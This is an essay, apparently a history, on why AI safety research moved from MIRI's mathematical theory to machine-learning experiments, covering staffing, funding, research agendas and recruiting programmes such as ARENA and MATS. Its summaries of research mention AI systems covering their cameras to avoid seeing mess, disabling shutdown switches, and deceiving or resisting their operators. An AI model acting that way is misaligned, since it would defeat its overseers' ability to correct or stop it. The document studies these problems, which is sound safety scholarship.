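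Olah became a researcher at Google Brain without a doctorate or any other university degree. He was already known for his clear explanations of neural networks. At Google Brain, he worked on visualizing what the parts of a network respond to. Amodei had called progress on this kind of question the linchpin of the debate with MIRI. Someone outside machine learning could have recognized that the question was important, but would have had trouble starting work on it.

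Computing power explains less about these years than about later ones. The first human-feedback experiments used Atari games and a simple simulated figure that learned to do a backflip, and a well-equipped university could probably have run them. Amodei later led the training of the language model GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized processors, as Ngo recounts in *What just happened?*, and no charity or university department in the field could have done that.

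Grants explain only part of the change. Musk funded many small academic projects from 2016. But DeepMind, OpenAI and Google paid their own researchers, and Amodei, Olah and Leike had all moved into machine learning before Open Philanthropy made its large grants in 2017.

### Who wrote "Concrete Problems"

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which introduced many machine learning researchers to the subject. Open Philanthropy had already interviewed Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt together about machine learning and the goals that industry neglected. Amodei, Olah and Mané were at Google Brain, Schulman was a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI, and Steinhardt and Christiano were doctoral students.

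"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that can arise when a system learns. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it is slower. It might cover its own camera so that it sees no mess. Its owner might be too busy to check whether it throws away phones along with sweet wrappers. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or learn to clean offices and then behave dangerously in a factory. The researchers' training shows most clearly in the last two problems, which were established topics in reinforcement learning and statistics. The robot that covers its camera closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2013 example of AIXI keeping its reward button pressed, but the paper described the fault in a form that someone could reproduce in a small simulation and try to fix.

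The machine learning researchers who joined in this period kept the agent framing, as did Leike, who argued that people would want to build agents regardless of what safety researchers preferred. The agent framing alone therefore does not explain why MIRI chose theory.

### Theory at Berkeley

Stuart Russell's students had more conventional machine learning training than Leike or Christiano, but some of their best-known work was theoretical. In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave it $5,555,550 over five years, largely to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. Russell had not planned to announce a centre without substantial new funding, so in this case the money helped to bring people in. His collaborators included Pieter Abbeel, who had helped develop inverse reinforcement learning.

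That November, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel, Russell and their colleague Anca Dragan released "The Off-Switch Game" (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Yudkowsky had asked Steinhardt in 2013 how to design an AI that has no incentive to disable its own shutdown button, and the paper addresses almost the same question.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that, by its estimate, has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and wait, leaving the owner free to switch it off. An owner who knows what they want will allow the action if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. In general, if U is the unknown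 value of the action, waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than 0 or the expected value of U, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" is a proof about an idealized agent that maximizes expected utility, and following it doesn't require training a network. It came from a machine learning group at Berkeley, which suggests that Steinhardt's doubts about MIRI's agenda were not typical of people with his training. The group's training may still have shaped its solution. Yudkowsky had asked about an AI with a fixed goal, such as stacking blocks, whereas the Berkeley group made the robot uncertain about its goal and let it learn from what a person does, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The argument is limited because a robot that is certain what its owner wants gains nothing by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off,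 and one that expects its owner to make enough mistakes does better by ignoring the switch.

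## MIRI's machine learning agenda, 2016–2020

In July 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, to run alongside its work on logic and decision theory. A year later two of the agenda's four authors had left and MIRI was putting less work into it. MIRI then hired software engineers for a third line of research, which its leaders largely gave up in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares led the research throughout and kept most of their beliefs about AI while the staff around them changed. This period is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on whether staff or beliefs determined what MIRI worked on.

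### The newcomers' agenda

When Soares took charge in June 2015, MIRI had three researchers, and a fourth, Jessica Taylor, was due in August. Answering questions in June, Soares said he hoped that within five years MIRI would understand how to build a Friendly AI given unlimited computing power. He also said MIRI might later "spin up a second team" with a different approach, which he did not specify.

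Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined the same year, and by the next summer Taylor was leading a second programme. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) set out eight problems for it. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, all newcomers, wrote the paper with Yudkowsky.

| Problem | What a solution would do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Get a system to notice when its training data leave a new case undecided, and to ask |
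| Robust human imitation | Train a system to do a hard task the way a person would |
| Informed oversight | Get a system to help its overseer judge its work, for example by making plagiarism easy to spot |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Give a system goals about the world, such as real diamonds, and not about what its camera shows |
| Conservative concepts | Get a system asked for a burrito to make an ordinary one, and not a strange object that passes the test |
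| Impact measures | Discourage side effects, such as a broken vase |
| Mild optimization | Get a system to pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove a system's reasons to deceive its operators or resist being switched off |

*New paper* (2016), MIRI's blog post announcing the agenda, groups the first three problems together because they concern systems that act on what their users want in the short term. The list overlaps with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out a month earlier.

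When MIRI took questions online in October 2016, Soares called the new programme "a natural consequence of us bringing on new researchers with their own perspectives", rather than a change of strategy (MIRI 2016). This is good evidence for the supply explanation, which predicts that an agenda will change when different people arrive.

Although the agenda took a machine learning perspective, none of its four authors was clearly a machine learning expert. Taylor and Critch are doubtful cases. Taylor had a master's degree in computer science. Critch had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and his thesis applied algebraic geometry to hidden Markov models, which are statistical models used in machine learning. LaVictoire also had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, had worked at a search start-up, and had helped write the paper on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code.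 Yudkowsky was self-taught.

Two assumptions about AI set the agenda apart. The slides for a talk that August, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), say that future AI systems might be substantially similar to existing machine learning systems, and that general AI might come soon. In a discussion of that year's fundraiser, someone speaking for MIRI called this a relatively pessimistic scenario, since there would be little time for safety research and the AI would be no more principled than deep learning. Someone could plan for that scenario without expecting it. Taylor also gave a more personal reason in the October discussion, saying she would have "quite a lot of difficulty" thinking about the whole subject without thinking about how to train a learning system with feedback.

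### Quantilizers

Taylor had already proposed a partial solution to the problem of mild optimization. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is where a flaw in its utility function does the most damage. Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI that fills the world with smiling faces has this problem, because actually making people happy would produce fewer smiles.

A quantilizer chooses randomly among high-ranking actions instead of always taking the best one. Its designers choose a fraction *q* and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some process they trust, such as a careful person doing the same job. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches *q*, and picks one of those in proportion to their base probabilities.

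Suppose *q* is 0.1 and the base distribution covers a million plans that a person is equally likely to choose. Ten of them would be disastrous, so the person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a disaster. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 100,000 plans. In the worst case, all ten disasters score well enough to be in this group, and the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one, ten times the person's risk. A maximizer is certain to choose a disaster if one of the ten scores highest.

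The same limit applies to any kind of harm. Let P(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *h*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the harm it does.

1. Actions outside the top tenth have no chance of selection.
2. The actions in the top tenth have a combined base probability of 0.1. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by ten.
3. So it chooses any action *a* with probability at most 10 × P(*a*).
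4. Its expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of the probability of choosing *a* times *h*(*a*). This is at most the sum of 10 × P(*a*) × *h*(*a*), which is ten times the expected harm of the base distribution.

For a general *q*, the limit is 1/*q* times the base harm. The designers don't need to know what *h* is; they only need to trust that the base distribution is fairly safe, which is easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

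No other rule with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. A rule that made some action more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore give each action at most ten times its base probability. Within that limit, expected utility is highest when the best actions get as much probability as allowed, and the probability runs out exactly at the end of the top tenth of the base distribution.

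The guarantee gets weaker when the task is hard. If only one human plan in a million would work, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. Lowering *q* to one in a million solves that, but raises the limit on harm to a million times the base level. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. If an AI quantilizes six decisions in a row at *q* = 0.1, a harmful combination of six steps can become up to 10⁶, or a million, times as likely as it would be if a human chose them, even if each step looks ordinary.

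This is a theorem, and proving it requires no data or trained network. Machine learning is needed only to supply the base distribution, for instance by training a system to imitate people. So a researcher could work on an agenda about machine learning with the same methods used on Newcomb's problem.

Taylor worked largely in this way and said so. In October 2016 she described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who could take thorny philosophical problems and "break off parts of them to formalize mathematically". She said most AI researchers asked how to build a practical system that achieves some result, while MIRI asked how to achieve it in principle, given unlimited computing power or extremely powerful learning systems. One of her aims for the machine learning agenda was to build theoretical tools. She also co-wrote "Logical Induction", MIRI's main theoretical result of 2016, which gives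 a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

### Visitors from machine learning

The new agenda did bring machine learning researchers to MIRI. Between August 2016 and April 2017, MIRI held four short workshops for people with machine learning backgrounds. Eleven people attended the first, including Christiano, Krakovna, Hadfield-Menell and Filan. They discussed how to penalize side effects, how to judge an explanation of a plan, and how to model Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when people target it. At the third workshop, participants compared quantilizers with regularization, a standard way to keep a learning system from fitting its training data too closely.

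These were the people MIRI had lacked in 2013, and they were willing to spend a weekend on its problems. But Krakovna and Christiano soon took jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI, which could offer them engineers and computers.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, said in October that Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász would soon join to concentrate on agent foundations, and that he hoped the next couple of hires would be for machine learning. The next two, Marcello Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat, both came from Google in April 2017. According to MIRI, Eisenstat had worked there on automatically constructing deep learning models, which probably counts as machine learning expertise. Herreshoff had gained a background in machine learning during five years as a software engineer. But Eisenstat came to study the foundations of reasoning, and Herreshoff was interested in logical uncertainty and agents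 that reason about themselves.

The strong supply explanation can't easily account for Eisenstat and Herreshoff, since both could have worked on Taylor's agenda but neither was hired to. A defender could reply that their earlier training was in mathematics. Eisenstat had done research in mathematical logic at university, and Herreshoff had been proving theorems with Yudkowsky since his student days. They may have liked mathematics more than their jobs at Google.

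### What became of the agenda

The first sign of trouble appeared in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published that spring. MIRI rated its progress in five areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and it placed most of the machine learning agenda under two of them, error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted a 3 in each for 2016 but gave itself a 1 in error tolerance and a 2 in value specification. It had given its work on logical uncertainty and a related problem a 5 two years in a row. For 2017, Soares expected only a 1 in both of the machine learning areas.

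These grades are weak evidence about the agenda. It was less than a year old, and the grades rewarded depth, which favoured problems MIRI had worked on for longer. Soares's forecasts also took into account how many hours researchers would spend, so a low number may mean he had already decided to spend little time on the subject. He was pessimistic about some of the theory too, predicting a 1 for agents that trust their successors, the subject of the Löbian obstacle, though MIRI later reported significant progress on it that year. Taylor had recently been working with Eisenstat and Garrabrant on a theoretical flaw in Solomonoff induction, which is that some of its hypotheses might behave like agents with their own goals.

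The update also reported that senior staff now thought general AI was likely to come sooner than they had expected, partly because of AlphaGo's success. MIRI concluded that it should give more weight to scenarios in which general AI "shares various features in common with present-day machine learning systems". Taylor's agenda was based on the assumption that it would. If MIRI had chosen its work only on the basis of its beliefs about AI, it should have put more effort into the agenda that year.

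Instead the agenda shrank. MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* that research priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting the departure of LaVictoire and Taylor and the arrival of Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another co-author of "Logical Induction". Taylor returned for a workshop in November as an independent researcher, and Critch attended as a member of UC Berkeley. Of the agenda's four authors, only Yudkowsky was still listed under MIRI's name.

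MIRI gave a different reason more than a year later, in its *2017 in Review* (2018). It said that it still considered the problems highly important but had found work on them "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. It also said that it had spent less than planned mainly because the researchers on the machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, "on good terms", but it did not say why they had wanted to move on.

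MIRI first gave the change of staff as its explanation, and later a judgement about the research. Both can be true, and MIRI may even have reached the judgement earlier without mentioning it, which would fit the poor grades. But whether a problem is tractable depends on who is trying to solve it, and after mid-2017 the people most interested in this one were gone. The remaining staff would naturally have found it harder to make progress on than logic. MIRI could have hired replacements, since it raised $5.8 million in 2017, by far its best year for donations, but it chose to spend the money on something else.

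*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside assessment, described MIRI as focused on mathematics research that academics were unlikely to produce. The same description would have fit MIRI before the machine learning agenda. The agenda's leader had split her time between it and theory, and she left after about a year.

### Engineers for a different kind of AI

MIRI planned to hire engineers before the departures it announced in July. In its spring 2017 update, it was already looking for software engineers to "rapidly prototype, implement, and test AI safety ideas related to machine learning". The plan also predated MIRI's largest windfall, $1.01 million from a cryptocurrency investor on 30 May, which it reported in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). Funding did limit how many engineers MIRI could afford.

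That December MIRI (2017) set a target of about ten new research staff in two years, most of them engineers, and said it particularly wanted people with machine learning experience. Its first two hires were engineers, but MIRI was still choosing people who already shared its concerns. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years at Google, but he also had a doctorate in mathematics, on the abstract algebra behind a type of quantum computer. In 2015 Soares had thanked him by name as one of MIRI's most generous individual donors. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search start-up and had earlier attended MIRI's summer programme, where he studied the consequences of proposed goals for AI.

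In *2018 Update*, published that November, Soares (2018) wrote that until recently MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by adding "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but that it could now use good engineers from many backgrounds. It wanted people as capable as the best programmers at Google, and applicants needed no doctorate, no machine learning background and no "1-in-a-million test score". Less than ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had said Google was not nearly high-end enough and had asked for olympiad winners.

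MIRI still recruited much as Muehlhauser had planned in 2012, looking for ability first and conviction second. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops with CFAR to teach AI risk and rationality to computer scientists who were probably good enough for its technical jobs. It also helped some programmers take time off to learn new skills.

Machine learning had gone from being an advantage to being unnecessary within a year because the research aimed to find a new foundation for AI to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. Soares thought that a general AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to make safe. He listed two other themes: finding parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and running experiments on deeper alignment problems than people had so far put into software. The new methods did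 not need to compete with deep learning, and he warned that they would not be classifying images any time soon.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with strict types. A type specifies what a piece of code takes in and gives back, such as a list of numbers in and a single number out, and code that breaks the specification will not compile. In type theory, the branch of logic behind this, a type can express a mathematical statement, and any program of that type is a proof of the statement. When Soares promised engineers clear feedback on their work, his examples were "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" To a type theorist these can be the same question. An engineer who works this way has more in common with a logician than with someone who trains neural networks. MIRI also recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

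Soares stressed the continuity, telling readers that anyone who was not excited by MIRI's theories of decision-making and logical uncertainty probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. He traced the ideas to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, and said that Fallenstein had begun an early version about three years before, when MIRI had no engineers. In April 2016 she had taken part in a MIRI workshop on type theory and systems that model themselves. The leaders therefore had the idea first and then looked for people who could carry it out, which fits the demand explanation.

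He did see the staff's shared taste for foundations as one reason MIRI was well placed to succeed. Many had backgrounds in physics, and the programmers tended to like type theory, formal logic or probability. That taste is also a reason to expect that MIRI would have kept finding foundations important.

### Secrecy and the end of the project

Outsiders know these themes and tools but not the results, because MIRI had decided to keep most new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Soares gave several reasons for this policy. MIRI had long feared helping someone build a more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would do that. Researchers also said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and writing for outsiders took time. But Soares expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers and to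 get useful criticism.

He did describe one result from the older agenda. While working on the new research, he had stumbled on a solution to the original problem of an agent that must trust its successors, and he said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Later that season MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming, and MIRI did not include it in the public work it highlighted two years later.

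Hiring went fairly well. Between setting its target and the end of 2019, MIRI added eight research staff, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the team to 20. MIRI later described 2017 to 2020 as its "engineering-heavy" period.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, or the theory. Part of the problem was speed, because they thought general AI might arrive before they finished. Some staff still hoped to rescue the research.

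MIRI announced this without publishing the programs, the theory behind them or the experiments, so outsiders cannot check which of Soares's three possible causes was right, or whether a team with more machine learning expertise would have noticed the trouble earlier. A critic might say that people who knew how hard it is to compete with gradient descent would never have started. Soares anticipated this objection in 2018, writing that many attempts of this kind were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but that MIRI's had a chance.

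In 2020, some of the staff left because MIRI was moving away from "lines they were particularly suited for". In 2017, the departures had come before the change in priorities, or at least MIRI had announced them first. The order may have differed because of whose agenda it was. Staff could add a topic to MIRI's research, but it would last only if the leaders believed in it. Taylor and the other newcomers had supplied the machine learning agenda, and without them nobody in charge cared enough to continue it. The engineers worked on ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, and their project lasted until two of those three lost hope in it.

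MIRI kept those beliefs after the failure. By 2020 it was spending more than $7 million a year, and language models such as GPT-3 had given researchers far more to experiment on than they had in 2013, so a lack of money or systems was not forcing it to do theory. But its research leaders remained pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, and said their next work was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. MIRI also continued its older work on agent foundations, which had its own staff, and did not close it until later.

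The public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was theoretical. Garrabrant had a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had one for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. MIRI cautioned that its published work was not typical of its private work. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, still wrote about machine learning. That year he compared 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe using methods similar to existing ones, and he analysed several such proposals using complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require.

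## Recruiting since 2018

Until about 2018, people who wanted to work on AI safety usually had to impress an institute directly, at a workshop or on LessWrong. Training programmes now do much of the selection. ARENA, a machine learning course in London, received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 round, and 27 people started it. The programmes still recruit partly through networks that grew out of the early community, but they mainly train people to run experiments. This suggests that a rationalist or mathematical background isn't enough to make someone a theorist, since many of these recruits should otherwise have become theorists.

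### Conviction before skill

Four programmes show how the way in changed.

| Programme | Whom it looked for | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists, run by MIRI and CFAR | Computer scientists and programmers who were probably good enough for MIRI's technical jobs | Learned about AI risk and rationality |
| Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, run by the safety organization Redwood Research | Programmers interested in making AI safe | Learned to build and train neural networks |
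| ARENA | People likely to choose safety over general AI work, with technical aptitude, especially in Python | Trained networks, looked inside them and tested language models |
| MATS | People committed to reducing AI risk who showed research potential | Did research with a mentor for about three months |

Muehlhauser's 2012 plan was to find people with mathematical ability and then interest them in AI risk. The workshops for computer scientists also started with ability, in programming rather than mathematics. ARENA looks first for conviction about AI risk, because the skills it teaches are just as useful to someone who wants to make AI more powerful. It advertises in narrow channels to reach people who already know something about AI safety, then gives them a coding test and an interview.

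Earlier rounds of the course had leaned towards software engineers, but only four of the 26 people who finished it in 2026 had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. Twelve of the 26 had or were working towards doctorates, eight master's degrees and six bachelor's degrees. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

Participants rated their own skills out of ten before and after the course. The average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for testing language models. One participant, who had spent a day building the early language model GPT-2 from scratch, described learning "months of work in just a few hours". On average, participants thought learning the whole course alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks.

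At 40 hours a week, that comes to 384 hours, less than the nearly 500 hours Soares spent learning logic and related subjects in 2013. The comparison is rough because participants were guessing, Soares had a job and no teacher, and much of the software and teaching material that makes the course quick did not exist in 2013. Five weeks of study would not make anyone a machine learning expert in the strict sense, but it seems that a capable person can learn enough to begin experiments in a few months. A lack of machine learning skill could therefore have delayed MIRI's staff, but it is hard to see how it could have kept them on theory for years if their leaders had wanted experiments.

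The course may have had less effect on people's careers than on their skills. At the end, six participants had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

### Who gets into MATS

MATS has grown from 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24 to about 120 offers for the summer of 2026. It offered each participant a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. If everyone accepted, the computing money alone would come to about $1.44 million. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent $1.75 million on everything in 2014. A lack of money and computers is therefore much less of an obstacle to a new experimenter than it was.

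MATS once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. By May 2026 it stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five rounds of applications. Theory was still one of the five tracks open to applicants for that summer, along with empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, and computing infrastructure.

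The analysis also found that groups working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill. Groups working on control, which tries to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing damage, cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Both kinds of group do experiments, so the people most eager to recruit a mathematician who applies to MATS may be experimenters. In 2012, nobody recruiting for AI safety was an experimenter.

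About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and roughly one in 18 received an offer. With so many applicants, MATS had to ask whether success at short problems with known answers predicts success at research. Readers had asked Muehlhauser the same question about olympiad medals.

The analysis drew its evidence from CodeSignal, a standard coding test. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one would have the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those who got in, scores had almost no relation to how well mentors later rated their work. This held in three rounds, and the analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

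Coding ability may still matter even if coding scores don't predict performance among the people a programme admits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that performance depends equally on a coding score and a research score, and that the programme takes people whose scores add up to about 150. Someone with 90 for coding and 60 for research performs as well as someone with 60 for coding and 90 for research, so the coding score predicts nothing among those admitted. Someone with 30 for coding and 60 for research would have struggled, but wasn't admitted. For the same reason, it would be hard to judge the value of olympiad medals from the careers of people whom MIRI chose partly for their medals.

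Applications generally predicted mentors' ratings poorly. In three rounds, everything the analysts could measure in them accounted for 8 to 34 per cent of the variation. The ratings were also imprecise, because mentors who liked a person tended to give high marks for everything. A reference from an AI safety organization helped an applicant more than any other kind, which favours people who already know someone in the field, whatever their training.

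### The same readers, different work

Yudkowsky's writing still draws people into the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an essay from a publication that covers AI, reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter novel with their decision to join. Many alignment researchers also publish first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong. But most of them did not take up the decision theory Yudkowsky was working on when he wrote the essays.

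DeepMind's safety team is a good example of how little background could matter when an employer assigns people to experiments. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met regarded its stated aim of building general AI as an eccentricity. *What just happened?* recounts that the safety team therefore had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds. Yet in 2019 Ngo worked with Leike and Miljan Martic on training characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions in ordinary language, rather than on the theory that the team's backgrounds would suggest. He recalls getting very little done because he felt alienated from the work.

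Jacob Hilton, who attended one of MIRI's 2013 workshops, has gone back and forth between theory and experiment. At OpenAI he worked on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet and the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He also wrote a deep learning curriculum that helped teach a generation of safety researchers to run experiments. ARENA combined it with material from Redwood's bootcamp to make its own course. Hilton now runs the Alignment Research Center, which does theory.

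The field could also have moved away from theory without any researcher switching to experiments. Todd estimated that it had about 30 researchers in 2017, and *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, puts the number at about 300. The two estimates may have used different counting rules. But even if all 30 had been theorists and remained so, theory's share would have fallen to 10 per cent if all 270 newcomers did experiments. The newcomers' choices therefore mattered more than any switching by the original researchers, and the newcomers chose at a time when capable language models existed and companies were hiring people to study them.

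Some of those choices had little to do with skill or belief. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that anyone would want to work on interpretability, since students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Ngo admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. In 2012 nobody could have taken up AI safety for the prestige, so the people who entered the field were unusually interested in its ideas. The shift away from theory may have come partly from later recruits having other reasons to join.

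### Where mathematicians are still wanted

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. Its leaders had decided to focus on warning the public and governments, because they no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. The team's mathematicians still had their skills, so the supply explanation can't account for this. The decision followed from a belief about AI, and a different belief about AI had helped to create the team.

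Other groups still look for mathematicians, but mostly to study systems that learn. One is the Alignment Research Center. Its researchers want to predict what a trained network will do by reasoning about its structure as well as by running it. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described a principle for this, the presumption of independence. If X and Y are two quantities and you know of no connection between them, you estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages:

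E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

If you later find a connection, you correct the estimate.

Suppose a network does something disastrous only when two conditions hold inside it, and each holds for 1 input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, both will hold for 1 input in 100 million, so testing a million random inputs has a 99 per cent chance of revealing nothing wrong. A researcher who can identify the two conditions from the network's structure can estimate the risk without seeing the disaster. The difficult part is finding general rules for correcting such estimates as more connections are found, which is a problem for mathematicians. This gives them a reason to work on safety however many experimenters are available, because no practical number of tests will reliably reveal a sufficiently rare failure.

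Timaeus, a research organization founded in 2023, uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relies on algebraic geometry. Leike had given up on theory partly because nobody could explain why large networks learn from so few examples. Singular learning theory offers part of an answer. A tiny model that multiplies its input by *a* × *b* has two adjustable numbers, but only their product affects what it does, so many different settings give the same behaviour.

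In ordinary statistics, a model with *d* adjustable numbers pays a penalty for complexity of about (*d*/2) × ln *n* after *n* examples. The tiny model has two adjustable numbers, so its penalty should be about ln *n*. But if the correct product is zero, either number can be zero while the other takes any value. So many settings are correct that the main part of the penalty is only half as large. Working out the true penalty for a real network, where millions of numbers interact, requires mathematics that few machine learning researchers have studied. Timaeus hopes to use the theory to follow how a network's abilities form during training, so its mathematicians also need networks to test their ideas on.

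A mathematician at the University of Melbourne has argued for "aggressively" recruiting academics and their students into AI safety. Some of his own students had already moved into the field. He expected his machine learning colleagues to join only if they found the work interesting or thought it would raise their status, and to drift towards research that also makes AI more capable. He still thought this would be better than what they were doing. In 2013, a LessWrong contributor had warned MIRI that mathematicians who came for the puzzles might drift in the same way.

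The Iliad conferences bring together people who work on mathematical approaches to alignment. Wentworth, who wanted to recruit physicists, named Iliad as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. One of its organizers was flattered but uncomfortable. He thought it silly to dismiss all mainstream research, and called some of it exciting and some vitally important. He wrote that studying an AI's psychology might offend "a physicist's aesthetic", but that talking to the AI could still be a sensible way to learn about its attitudes. He treated the preference for theory as partly a matter of taste, and did not think his own side's taste should decide which research was worthwhile.

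These groups are small, and personal contacts matter in them too. Alex Altair recently chose people for Dovetail, a new agent foundations team. He told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier", because otherwise he has to vet a random person from the internet. If other theory groups hire the same way, their staff will resemble the people they already know, even if many other mathematicians are willing to join.

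For a round that closed in September 2026, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could reason well and showed promise in research. A mathematician can now learn to run experiments after joining the field, so applicants don't need to choose theory just because they lack machine learning skills. In 2013, the reading list for newcomers recommended more mathematics instead.

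### What those involved think now

Ngo believes the field lost something when it stopped recruiting mainly through ideas. He thinks the early rationalists were unusually good at taking a simple idea seriously and building on it, while academics tended to attack such ideas before anyone had developed them. The Harry Potter novel did nothing for anyone's reputation, but in his view it attracted people who could think clearly about alignment. Efforts to win over famous people, he argues, brought in money and attention, along with founders of AI companies who discussed the subject less sensibly than many anonymous commenters on LessWrong.

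Ngo also objects to the way funders judged theory. One of Dewey's reasons in 2017 for not giving MIRI much more money was that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many newcomers. Ngo replies that this left the decision to people who did not yet take the danger seriously. His *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) calls it "a significant mistake" that Open Philanthropy and others, including Ngo himself, pushed safety researchers so hard to use the concepts of machine learning.

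If Ngo is right, the funders judged research partly by whom it would attract, much as MIRI had. In 2013 Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle because other people could work on it, and MIRI expected those people to be mathematicians. In 2017 Dewey rated agent foundations lower partly because machine learning researchers would not want to work on it. In both cases, the people each man hoped to recruit influenced the agenda before they joined the field.

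Ngo has a stake in agent foundations, but he dismissed it for his first five years in AI safety, so his opinion didn't come from training in the subject. Other readers of his history pointed out good reasons for the turn to engineering. If AI improves gradually, researchers can find and fix problems as they go, and they have less need for a complete theory in advance.

Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Ngo praises, thinks Ngo is too kind to the early community. Dai argues that people are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception. His main example is MIRI's plan to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal had asked who would catch that philosopher's mistakes. On this view, recruiting better mathematicians could not have saved the plan, because MIRI's main weaknesses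 were in strategy and philosophy.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Either way, he argued, a plan that begins with theory does little damage if the theory is never developed. Dai replied that he had found no clear retraction until much later. He said Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him that it was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards general AI. By then, he said, MIRI was shifting its goal from a fully Friendly AI to one that would carry out a limited task. Ngo and Dai disagree about whether MIRI's leaders had the judgement to choose a strategy, but neither thinks MIRI did theory because its staff could do nothing else.

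Dai's career shows that worrying about AI doesn't always lead someone to work on it. As a first-year student in 1994, he read a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge that made him fear an AI takeover. He assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, so he went into cryptography. He now finds it puzzling that the task fell to "a bunch of kids/students". Ngo isn't surprised, because he thinks young people and outsiders, who have less to lose, usually start new fields. Dai points out that established researchers founded cryptography and game theory. If Dai is right that it's unusual for students to start a field, something other than a liking for mathematics must explain the lack of senior scientists among AI safety's founders.

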